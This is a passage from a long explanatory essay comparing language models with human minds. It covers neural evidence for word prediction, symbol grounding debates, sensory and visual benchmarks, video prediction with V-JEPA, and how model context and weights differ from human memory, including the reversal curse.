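The researchers then replaced the brain recordings with fixed word vectors and the sound of the speech, neither of which can predict anything. Both signs of prediction appeared again. They still appeared in the sound after the researchers removed from each word's vector everything that a linear formula could work out from the previous word. The results were similar for the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues used. In another set of recordings, with computer-generated speech, the advantage for predictable words was missing from both the brain activity and the sound, as we would expect if this sign comes from the recording that people hear.

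The finding about GPT-2's wrong guesses may have the same explanation. A wrong guess still fits the preceding words, so its vector probably contains information about them too. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, likewise conclude that the activity before a word does not show that the brain is preparing for that word. Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on Schönmann and colleagues' study, points out that all such comparisons are correlational and calls for experiments that test causes.

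Schönmann and colleagues accept that people predict language. Plenty of other evidence supports this, such as the brain's stronger response to surprising words, which the 2026 review *Linguistics and human brain* describes as reliable. But a response that comes after a word is indirect evidence of prediction, because it might reflect the effort of fitting the word into the sentence. *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models* (2026) attributes the response around 400 milliseconds after a word begins mainly to this effort, and notes that predictable words produce it too.

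### Models that predict too well

Reading times are another sign of prediction, since people read predictable words faster. For years, models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting how long people would take to read it. Oh and Linzen (2026) explain in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that this trend has reversed since about 2022. Newer models can predict words that surprise most readers. A model that has learned where Elvis Presley was born predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many people do not know his birthplace.

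Models also have less trouble with misleading sentences. In "The old man the boat", most readers get stuck because they take "man" as a noun, when it is a verb meaning "crew" and "the old" is its subject. Models predict only mild difficulty with such sentences, perhaps because they can track several interpretations at once. People and models both predict words, but a model can get better at this while becoming less like a human reader.

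Studies of the broader match between models and brains also disagree. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) found that the order of a model's layers corresponds to the order of activity over time in Broca's area, a language region. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) found that the match depends on the main, general features of a model's activations rather than its quirks. But *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reanalysed several sets of recordings with much stricter controls, and none of 146 comparisons passed. Deliberately corrupted versions of the model's activations, such as ones shifted in time, explained the apparent matches.

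Jia's standard may be too strict, because each comparison had to pass all of several tests. In one data set, even one person's brain activity failed to match another's on one of these tests. The reanalysis is a good reason to distrust high correlations on their own, but not to conclude that models and brains have nothing in common.

### What would refute the theory?

It is hard to say what evidence would disprove predictive processing. If the brain does not seem to predict words, a defender can say that it predicts something more abstract, or that prediction only guides learning. Antonello and Huth find both ideas plausible but too vague to test. They would count the discovery of a neural circuit that learns by predicting as strong evidence for the theory. Schönmann and colleagues suggest a more modest test of whether brain activity before a word contains more information about that word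 than the preceding speech does. Their own recordings did not show this, though they think less noisy ones might.

A related problem is that the theory has both a specific and a very general form. *The two conceptions of Active Inference* criticizes the use of the name for both a design for intelligent systems and a theory of what it is to be an agent. Experiments can refute claims about a design, such as the claim that certain connections in the brain carry errors. The general theory is based on the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston points out that the literature on the principle is full of phrases like "as if" and "appears to". A thermostat also behaves as if it expected the room to be at 20 degrees and acted to make this true, but nobody would conclude that it contains an expectation.

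If "the brain predicts" means only that the brain behaves as if it predicts, the description also fits language models and thermostats, and the comparison tells us little about thought. The more specific version of the claim allows a more useful comparison, but the evidence for it is weaker for language than popular accounts suggest.

### Predicting the results of one's own actions

Friston and other supporters of active inference accept that brains and generative AI both learn to predict, but they think action is the crucial difference. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, in *Generating meaning* (2024), argue that a living thing has to control what happens to it to survive, so its model of the world must predict the sensory results of its own actions. It constantly tests that model by acting. In their view, this contact with the world gives the model its meaning and is essential for genuine understanding.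 A language model, by contrast, learns passively from text that others have produced.

Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, describe how organisms' actions shape what they sense and learn over different timescales. An action such as an eye movement comes before almost every sensation. Over minutes or years, organisms act to meet their needs and choose many of the experiences they learn from. Even simple animals can distinguish the effects of their own movements from other events, because the brain uses a copy of each movement command to predict the movement's effects. Organisms also use signals from inside the body, such as hunger, to judge which outcomes are good or bad for them.

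Acting makes it easier to discover causes. Suppose a child notices that a lamp is on whenever a switch is down. The switch might control the lamp, or it might control a fan that a parent always turns on along with the lamp. The child can find out by pressing the switch, while someone who only watches may have to wait a long time for a case that distinguishes the two explanations. *Perception as self-organizing interaction* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems that can explore and test their predictions perceive more robustly than those that learn only from fixed data.

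However, a learner can benefit from other people's experiments, and text contains many reports of them. None of the Manhattan models chose its own routes, but the one trained on random walks formed a better map than those trained on the shortest routes because its data was more varied. Pezzulo and colleagues concede that agency might be unnecessary with large and diverse enough data, but reply that a system limited to human data may never learn more than people know. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 make this reply harder to defend, at least in a field where a model can check its own results.

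The argument also combines two claims. Experiments can test the first, that acting is a good way to learn an accurate model of the world. The second is that only a creature with something at stake can mean anything by its predictions. This claim depends on a theory of meaning, so better performance by a passive model would not refute it. On the permissive definition, a state can be a thought even if it doesn't matter to the system that has it.

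### Language that generates itself

In *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz takes almost the opposite view of meaning. Barenholtz asks readers to imagine clay tablets in an unknown script and an algorithm that can work out the right side of each tablet from the left. We would still want to know what the symbols mean. Yet language models have learned to talk from this kind of structure, without seeing anything red or travelling any distance. Barenholtz concludes that the role of words is to produce more language, mental images and coordinated action, and that they do not get their meaning by pointing at things.

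Barenholtz thinks people produce language in much the same way, generating each word from the ones before. People often begin a sentence without knowing how it will end, and they back up when it goes wrong. Barenholtz's earlier essay, *LLMs are Doing What We Do. Maybe That's A Problem. Maybe not* (2025), extends this to thought, which it calls "likely fundamentally autoregressive", meaning that each step is generated from the steps before it. But *How Do I Know What to Say Next?* (2026) notes that Barenholtz does not claim the brain is literally a language model.

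If this is right, producing one word at a time does not distinguish models from human speakers. It does not prevent planning either. Claude chose its rhymes early, and people can have a punchline ready before they start a joke.

The main argument for this view is the success of language models. Barenholtz reasons that if human language depended on something else, such as grammatical rules or a connection to the world, it would be very surprising if language also contained everything needed to generate it. A less surprising explanation is that people talk about a world in which kettles boil and then whistle, so their sentences follow an order that a model can learn, even if the speakers were thinking about kettles, not words. One reader replied to Barenholtz that children first learn words such as "mummy" by hearing them used for particular people, and only later pick up the patterns among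 words.

The argument also resembles the reasoning that Antonello and Huth criticise, because it assumes that what works for a model must be what the brain does. Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. According to Oh and Linzen, an English-speaking child has heard or read at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 learned from up to 15 trillion, about 150,000 times as many. This suggests that children have other help, possibly including seeing and handling the things people talk about.

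### Acting through tools

The objection that models are passive applies to a model that only reads its training text, but many current models can also search the web, run programs and edit files. The model still produces only tokens. A separate program detects tokens that form a command, carries out the command and usually adds the result to the model's text. Orbitaplex's *LLMs* (2026), a sceptical blog post, describes this process and treats it as a reason to think that models do not really act. But the brain also moves nothing by itself. It sends signals to muscles and receives information about the result through the senses.

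More importantly, the results of an action can correct the model. For example, an agent can run a program and learn from the error message that its code does not work, much as a person might walk up to a tree to see how far away it is. In the protein experiments, models also chose which evidence to gather.

Tool use therefore changes the last row of the comparison between perceivers and models. It can also affect how models learn. During post-training, developers can reward a model for completing tasks with tools, so that its parameters change according to the results of its own actions. This kind of learning does not require a body. Pezzulo and colleagues themselves give the example of a digital sports coach that learns from athletes' performance which advice helps.

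Such systems still differ from animals in what they can test. An agent can learn that a file is missing by trying to open it, but it cannot lift a kettle to find out how heavy it is unless it controls a robot.

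## What words can teach about the sensed world, and what images and video add

A language model can learn from text that a full kettle is heavier than an empty one, though it cannot lift either. The dispute over whether such a system can know what "heavy" means is much older than language models. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called it the symbol grounding problem. Someone who speaks no Chinese cannot learn the language from a Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Harnad argues that a symbol needs some connection, through the senses, to the thing it names. *Language writ large*, his dialogue with ChatGPT, applies this argument to today's systems and concludes that language models completely lack this connection. It suggests that they do so well because human language, in very large amounts, has regularities of its own that they can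 exploit.

### The octopus and the bear

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. For example, the intention behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window, which is outside language. Training text contains the expressions but not the intentions, so they argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn the relation between them.

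In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and takes one speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can pass by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because similar messages used to get that reply. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

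Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice, so the prediction that text-trained systems would fail such tests has not held up. But the octopus had overheard only two people, while a current model was trained on many descriptions of bears and sticks, so a critic can say that the model recombines other people's advice and still does not know what a bear is.

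The argument depends mostly on how meaning is defined. If meaning is a link to something outside language, the text does not contain it, but a system could still infer what lies behind the text, as Othello-GPT inferred the state of the board. Bender and Koller accept that people can communicate about abstract worlds, such as computer file systems, and the state of a board game seems similar.

### Meaning without contact

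Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus argument assumes a word's meaning depends on what it refers to. They think meaning comes largely from the role a concept plays in relation to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "justice", "prime number" and "quark" as examples of concepts nobody learns by sight. Text can teach such relations. Piantadosi and Hill add that a model's design, training data and objective cannot settle whether it has meanings, so researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to each other.

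However, a system that knew only how colours relate to each other could not tell which of them is red. When Patel and Pavlick rotated all the colour names around the colour space, a GPT model learned the false names about as well as the real ones. Ordinary text contains much more information than that, for example that blood and ripe tomatoes are red. But "blood" and "tomato" are words too, so Harnad could ask the same question about them.

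Another reply is that a speaker can borrow the connection from other people. We can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having seen either, because we belong to a community that has long used those names. *Agentic Large Language Models* credits Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen with suggesting that models trained on that community's text may inherit reference in much the same way.

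Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that people confuse several things under the name "grounding". One is a link to perception and movement. Another, which they call referential grounding, is the link that makes an internal state refer to a particular thing, and they think the dispute is about this one. They argue that some language models have referential grounding because of their history, especially models trained further on human feedback, and that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

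*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this achieves, since Coelho Mollo and Millière take no position on whether such models understand anything. It would at least matter for thought in the permissive sense, because a thought has to be about something. Researchers remain divided. In a 2022 survey, about half of the language-processing researchers who responded agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

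### A thinker with no senses

The grounding objection assumes that thought requires senses. Chalmers (2024) tests this assumption in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a man created floating in empty space, unable to see or to feel his own limbs, who would still affirm that he exists.

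Chalmers begins with arithmetic, where it seems conceivable that a system without senses could judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. He holds that what we can conceive is possible unless something rules it out. One theory that might rule out such a system is that every concept is partly made of sensory experience, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Another is that every thought depends on the thinker's surroundings. Someone may need a connection to water to have the concept of water, but it is hard to see what surroundings the concept of "plus" would need.

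A critic may distrust this method because it relies on what people find easy to imagine. Science might discover that all thinking involves some process that depends on the senses. Chalmers accepts this possibility but sees no good candidate for such a process at present. He also thinks that a system that met every other condition for thinking would be doing something about as significant as thinking.

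Chalmers thinks pure thinkers could have thoughts about numbers, causes and themselves, but could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", and perhaps not "walking" either. Language would let them think about much more. After reading that Obama comes from Hawaii and was president of the United States, such a thinker could have thoughts about Obama, as people do about politicians they know only from newspapers. It could also use the word "red" knowledgeably, but only as Mary could, the scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

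If Chalmers is right, a system without senses can still think, but about a narrower range of things. We would expect text-trained models to do well on most concepts and worst on those closest to the senses and the body. Ellie Pavlick's article *Symbols and grounding in large language models* likewise treats the importance of grounding as a question for experiments. If text-trained and grounded systems have the same representations, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for them.

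### How much of the senses text records

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models to rate how similar two colours, sounds or tastes are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models received only descriptions. A colour, for example, appeared as a hex code such as #FF0000, which tells a screen how much red, green and blue to show. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair and compared the result with people's judgments:

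| What the models compared | Best correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Sounds of musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The middling figure for consonants is better than it looks, because the human participants also agreed less about consonants. When the researchers split them into two halves, the halves agreed with each other at only 0.46 for consonants, compared with 0.90 for pitch.

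The ratings also reproduced some known features of human perception. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar, and the models' similarity ratings rose at that interval. When the researchers plotted GPT-4's colour ratings so that similar colours lay close together, the colours formed the colour wheel.

Part of this may be calculation, since a program could estimate how similar two colours are from their hex codes without any information about how people see them. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same codes in English and in Russian, which has separate basic words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*). Out of 330 colours, GPT-4 mostly called 18 *siniy* and 33 *goluboy*, while Russian speakers mostly called 29 *siniy* and 26 *goluboy*. The codes were the same in both languages, so the difference between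 GPT-4's English and Russian answers must come from how people write about colours. GPT-4 did not always match people, though. In one comparison, its main choice was "turquoise" for 46 colours, while people mostly chose that word for only 15.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked beyond colour similarity in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared people and models on about 4,442 words, using ratings of 18 features for each word. Seven features were general, such as how pleasant or exciting something is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned movements of body parts, such as the hands or torso.

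For each feature, the researchers compared how closely each of four models' ratings matched an individual person's with how closely two people's ratings matched each other. They found no sign that the model did worse than a second person in 16 of 28 comparisons for general features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of those sensory and movement results came from GPT-4. The pattern was similar for concrete and abstract words. However, when the researchers compared the overall arrangement of words instead of single features, the two Google models did about equally badly on the senses and on movement.

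Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may be weak because people seldom describe movements in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Better text could close the gap in the first case but not in the second. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a later study in which training a model on some of the human ratings substantially improved its other sensory and motor ratings. This suggests that the model already had some of the information but did not use it when answering, although the training also taught it something about how people answer.

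Training on images seemed to help too. GPT-4, which had trained on images, matched people more closely than GPT-3.5 did, mainly on features connected with sight. How strongly a feature was connected with sight explained about 70% of the variation in the improvement, compared with 26% for Google's Gemini and its text-only predecessor PaLM. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of images from that of other changes between the models. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved no more on colour than on pitch or taste, so better training on text may explain much of its progress.

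In their commentary *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) welcome Xu and colleagues' approach as a way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through the senses. Newer models still seem to differ from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychological experiments with 21 models, asking for the properties of a concept instead of a rating. The models grounded abstract concepts in a way that differed greatly and consistently from people's. They came closer to people when they gave ratings. A model may therefore report, when asked, that an idea involves bodily feelings, but not mention them unprompted as a person would.

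### What blind people learn about appearance

People who have been blind from birth learn about colours and appearances largely from what others say. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* reports that these blind people and sighted people give almost indistinguishable judgments of how similar words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning. Blind people's brains also distinguish such words from purely abstract ones, responding differently to "rainbow" than to "freedom", and differently again to "rain", which they can feel and hear.

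Blind people's knowledge has gaps where language tends to leave out information. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, blind and sighted people agree that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but in one study only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when asked to sort them into groups.

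*Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of manufactured things whose colour has no function. People have reasons to mention that stop signs are red and can work out why they should all be the same colour, but they have less to say about the colour of a mug.

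*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind and sighted people differed most on animals, for which blind people listed fewer perceptual features. When asked to represent words with silent gestures, blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects that people do not handle, but just as often for objects that people do handle.

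These studies show that people can learn a great deal through language about a sense they lack, and the gaps in blind people's knowledge do not mean that they do not think about bears. But blind people have four other senses and a body, so they can learn what "large" means by touch and then apply the word to an elephant. A model trained only on text has no such starting point, so the comparison is better evidence for Chalmers's claim about limits than for the claim that text alone is enough.

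### How a language model reads an image

Many current language models also accept images. For example, LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, scales an image to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a patch is a list of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers.

A separate network, the image encoder, converts each patch into a vector and adds information about where the patch was. The encoder is itself a transformer, so attention can combine information from different patches. For instance, it can relate a handle in one patch to the mug in the next. A small network then converts the results into vectors of the same length as the language model's token embeddings:

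image vectors = converter(encoder(patches))

The language model receives these 576 vectors and the tokens of the user's question as one sequence, and processes both in the same way. Its attention heads can take information from the patch with the mug just as they can from the word "mug". The image vectors do not have to correspond to any words, so they are not simply a caption.

In this design, the encoder processes the image without access to the question. It has to preserve details such as the steam above a mug and the colour of every letter on a sign, because the user might ask about any of them.

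### Tests of seeing

In an early test, *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) asked simple questions about pairs of images and counted an answer only if the model got both images in a pair right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, while every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the 25% expected from guessing. In *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025), people got 90% right on a task that asked which colours were present in an image, and the best model got 6.67%.

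Models have improved greatly since then, but they still make mistakes on simple images. *HumanSightBench* (2026) collected 2,876 questions that people find easy, covering seven categories of perception, and found consistent weaknesses in current models.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably 18 recent models answer easy questions, with and without images. The exam has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in a group differ only in details. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

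On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. A stricter measure required a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. If its errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. Models from different companies often failed on the same question. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same version.

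Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image made up 31%, and miscounting objects 23%. Many answers were nearly right, such as a count that was off by one, and models repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. These shares are approximate because another AI model categorized the errors, though a second model got a similar figure for visual perception, 72%. About 58% of the questions came with an image, so models made errors at least about twice as often on questions with images as on those without.

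Longer reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon much more on symbolic tasks than on visual ones. With less reasoning, its reliability score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. A chain of thought can hold the intermediate steps of a calculation, but it cannot add detail to a picture.

People showed the opposite pattern. They were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and procedures (76%), whereas the models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and procedures. People and models answered partly different questions, so only the order of the categories can be compared. Because the researchers selected questions that some earlier model had got wrong, the exam shows where models are still weak, not how often they misread ordinary pictures.

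### Where the errors arise

If a model miscounts the steaming mugs in a picture, the image encoder may have lost the steam, or the language model may have failed to use information the encoder preserved. *Do You See Me* (2025) warns that a final answer alone may not show whether a model misread the picture, reasoned badly or made an arithmetic error.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* attributes the failures mainly to the encoder. Its pairs of images look clearly different to people, but CLIP, an encoder that many models used at the time, gave the two images in each pair very similar vectors. CLIP had learned to match pictures with captions, and captions rarely mention which way a dog is facing. Even an excellent language model will struggle to tell two images apart if their vectors are nearly the same. Rewording the questions and reordering the options did not remove the failures.

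The results of *Humanity's First Exam* are compatible with both explanations. Extra reasoning cannot restore a detail that the encoder has lost, but it may also help little if the language model reads the image vectors poorly, because the vectors stay the same. Expectations clearly play a part in some errors. In 8% of wrong answers, with or without images, the model overlooked a changed detail and answered a familiar version of the question. Some failures also come and go when the model answers the same question again. A typical encoder produces the same vectors for the same image each time, so the variation must arise later. The encoder may still have lost the detail, since a model that cannot see whether there are four mugs or five could sometimes guess correctly.

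Researchers could help settle this by training a probe to predict the number of steaming mugs from the encoder's output. If the probe succeeded on images where the model's answer was wrong, the language model would have received the information but not used it. If even a powerful probe failed, the encoder would more likely be the source of the error. Outsiders cannot run this test on the leading commercial models, because their activations are not public.

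Whatever causes this weakness in vision, it is shrinking. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the vision reliability score rose from 30.5% to 62.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90.2%. A model that misses a visual detail can still reason correctly from what it perceived, just as someone without their glasses may miscount the mugs but draw the right conclusion from their count.

### Predicting features of video

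Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that adding images to language models is enough. In an essay that Chalmers quotes, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that the knowledge of language models "begins and ends with more words". LeCun proposes that machines learn how the world works mainly from video, by predicting abstract features of what happens instead of tokens or pixels.

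If a ball rolls behind a screen while the leaves of a tree move in the wind, a system that predicts every pixel of the next second must guess the position of each leaf, which nobody could know. Most of its error will come from the leaves, although the ball matters more for understanding the scene. A system that predicts features can leave out the leaves' exact positions and still represent that the ball is about to emerge.

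V-JEPA, a model that LeCun helped to develop, works in this way. Training hides part of a video. An encoder turns the visible part into features, and a second network, the predictor, uses them to estimate the features of the hidden part. Training then reduces the difference:

error = |predicted features of the hidden part − actual features of the hidden part|

The system could make prediction trivial by giving every video the same features. To discourage this, the "actual" features come from a copy of the encoder that changes only slowly and that training does not adjust directly.

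*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) tested whether V-JEPA had learned any physics by adapting a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. The model processes two similar videos, one of which breaks a physical law, for example by having an object vanish while hidden behind a screen. A larger prediction error for the impossible video shows that the model distinguishes the two. V-JEPA did this on both artificial and real videos without any training for the task. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that received the videos as input, performed closer to chance.

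Some psychologists think that infants are born with basic knowledge about objects. The V-JEPA results suggest that a system can acquire such knowledge through a general learning method, although they do not show that infants do so. The model's accuracy varied across conditions and depended on its size and training videos. Its developers proposed training it on videos that resemble what infants see. But children also push, drop and lift things, and *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) casts doubt on whether video of any kind will be enough.

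LeCun's alternative still trains a network to predict, so the objection that language models merely predict would apply to V-JEPA too. LeCun disagrees with the developers of language models about what a system should predict. Unlike a text-only model, V-JEPA on its own can register that a ball has vanished from a video, but it has no word for "ball".

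## How human memory differs from a model's weights and context

A person can learn a fact from one sentence and use it for years. If a neighbour mentions that the ladder is behind the blue shed, the listener may walk straight there a month later. A language model that reads the same sentence can answer questions about the ladder immediately, but it normally retains none of that information in a new conversation the next day.

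### One fact in two stores

A model's weights (also called parameters) hold what it learned in training and normally stay fixed while people use it. Its context window holds the conversation so far.

The sentence about the ladder goes only into the context window. Each attention head computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare the key to an entry in a book's index, which helps a reader find a page, and the value to the text on that page. If the user later asks where the ladder is, a head compares the query at the end of the question with the key of every token so far:

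match = (query · key) / √D

share of attention = e^match / (sum of e^match over all tokens so far)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results, and D is the length of each list. The head then adds up the values, weighted by these shares. If "shed" matches best, most of the head's output comes from "shed", and the model can write the answer.

The software discards the keys and values when the conversation ends. A chat service may save the transcript and feed it back in later, or a developer may train a new model on it, but the network does neither by itself.

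A person first holds the sentence in working memory, which keeps a few items for a short time. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) explains how the memory can last longer. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, changes its connections quickly and can bind the ladder, the shed and the neighbour's voice into one memory after a single experience. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly. Each time the hippocampus reactivates the memory, connections in the neocortex change a little, until the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus. Reactivation can happen during sleep or when the person recalls the fact while awake, according to *A complementary learning systems model of how sleep moderates retrieval practice effects*.

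Much of the evidence comes from amnesia. A patient known as HM had large parts of the hippocampus and the surrounding tissue removed from both sides of his brain. Afterwards he had great difficulty remembering new events and had lost much of his memory of the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories and his intelligence seemed intact. In some severe cases of such damage, the loss reaches back 15 years or more and is milder for older memories. Rats showed a similar pattern over days and weeks. Those whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience later performed at chance, while those damaged later did much better. If the brain had simply made two copies at the start, one of which faded faster, a longer delay would not have helped.

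McClelland and colleagues used artificial neural networks to explain why the cortex should learn slowly. A network that trains on one new subject alone tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a network that trains only on penguins may begin to classify robins as flightless. If the new examples arrive gradually and mixed with old ones, the network can learn them while keeping its earlier knowledge. Language model pretraining also mixes examples from many subjects. The context window can take in a new fact immediately, as the hippocampus does, but nothing then transfers that fact to the weights.

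Later research has questioned the division between the two systems. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* points out that people can learn relationships across several events within minutes, apparently with the help of the hippocampus. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* argues that there is too little evidence for two systems that differ in speed or stability. Neither objection casts doubt on people's ability to keep a memory of a single event.

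A model in use resembles the amnesic patient HM in some ways. It has old knowledge and can follow a conversation, but it forms no lasting memory of the conversation. Amnesic patients can still improve with practice at skills such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror, but practice does not change a model's fixed weights. HM could clearly think, so the lack of lasting memory is not a good reason to deny that a model thinks. It does suggest that a model cannot build on what it worked out in an earlier conversation unless something outside the network keeps a record.

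### Looking up and rebuilding

People rebuild memories from fragments and general knowledge rather than replaying a recording. Someone describing last year's birthday dinner may include a guest who was abroad at the time. A language model's attention, by contrast, can go back to the earlier tokens themselves. Dehaene and Naccache therefore suspect that a model's sense of time is very different from a person's, because all past tokens are equally available to it, however far back.

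That is true of the network's wiring, but models do not always use all parts of the context equally well. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a school mathematics problem placed among similar problems with worked solutions. In a text of about 64,000 tokens, the model MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end but 8% of those in the middle. Among the five older models in the study, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. The models seem to have confused similar items, as people often do.

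DeepSeek-V3.2, however, did equally well in both positions, and at this length the scores of three of four newer models differed by at most 4 percentage points between positions. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four newer models again did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 points. Each score is based on only 50 problems, so the large drops are more reliable than the small differences.

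A long context can make a fact harder to find, perhaps partly because the attention formula divides attention among all the tokens. If "shed" has a match of 5 and 50 other tokens have a match of 0, "shed" gets 75% of the attention. With 100,000 other tokens, it gets about 0.15%, and it would need a match of about 11.5 to get half. Models can learn matches that strong, and the best ones now rarely fail to find a stated fact.

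Language models have more trouble when the answer is not written in the text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. In one task, the text said which cups had balls under them and then described a long series of swaps. The leading models, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had nearly perfect scores for finding facts, but on this and two similar tasks they often did no better than a naive strategy such as guessing. The researchers had told the models not to solve such tasks with code. A person watching the cups would only need to keep the current positions in mind and update them after each swap.

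Models also have difficulty learning something new from a long text. In *CL-bench* (2026), which tests this, every model did worse as the text grew longer. GPT-5.1, the best on long texts, solved 16.2% of the tasks with more than 32,000 tokens.

Facts in the weights are more like human memories, because a model has to reconstruct most of them. It could not have stored most of its training text word for word, and it sometimes fills gaps with plausible inventions. Forgetting may also be similar. Gershman and colleagues argue that the main limit on human memory is finding information that the brain still holds. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on invented facts one at a time. When the model seemed to have forgotten an earlier fact, the probabilities it gave to possible answers still contained traces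 of it.

### The reversal curse

A fact in the weights may be usable in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings, but always in the same order. The researchers then asked about the facts in both orders:

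| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the training text put the name before the description and the question gave the description, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. These figures are harder to interpret because the researchers did not know what text GPT-4 was trained on, and its developers may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals.

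Models can easily reverse a statement that is in the context window, so a model given the statement about the ladder can also answer a question about what is behind the blue shed. They fail to reverse it when the fact is only in the weights.

The likely cause is the training loss. In the statement about the composer, the name comes after the title, so training lowers the loss by making the title lead to the name. Making the name lead to the title would not lower the loss, because no prediction in that sentence depends on it. Berglund and colleagues call the gradient update "myopic", but offer this only as a sketch of an explanation.

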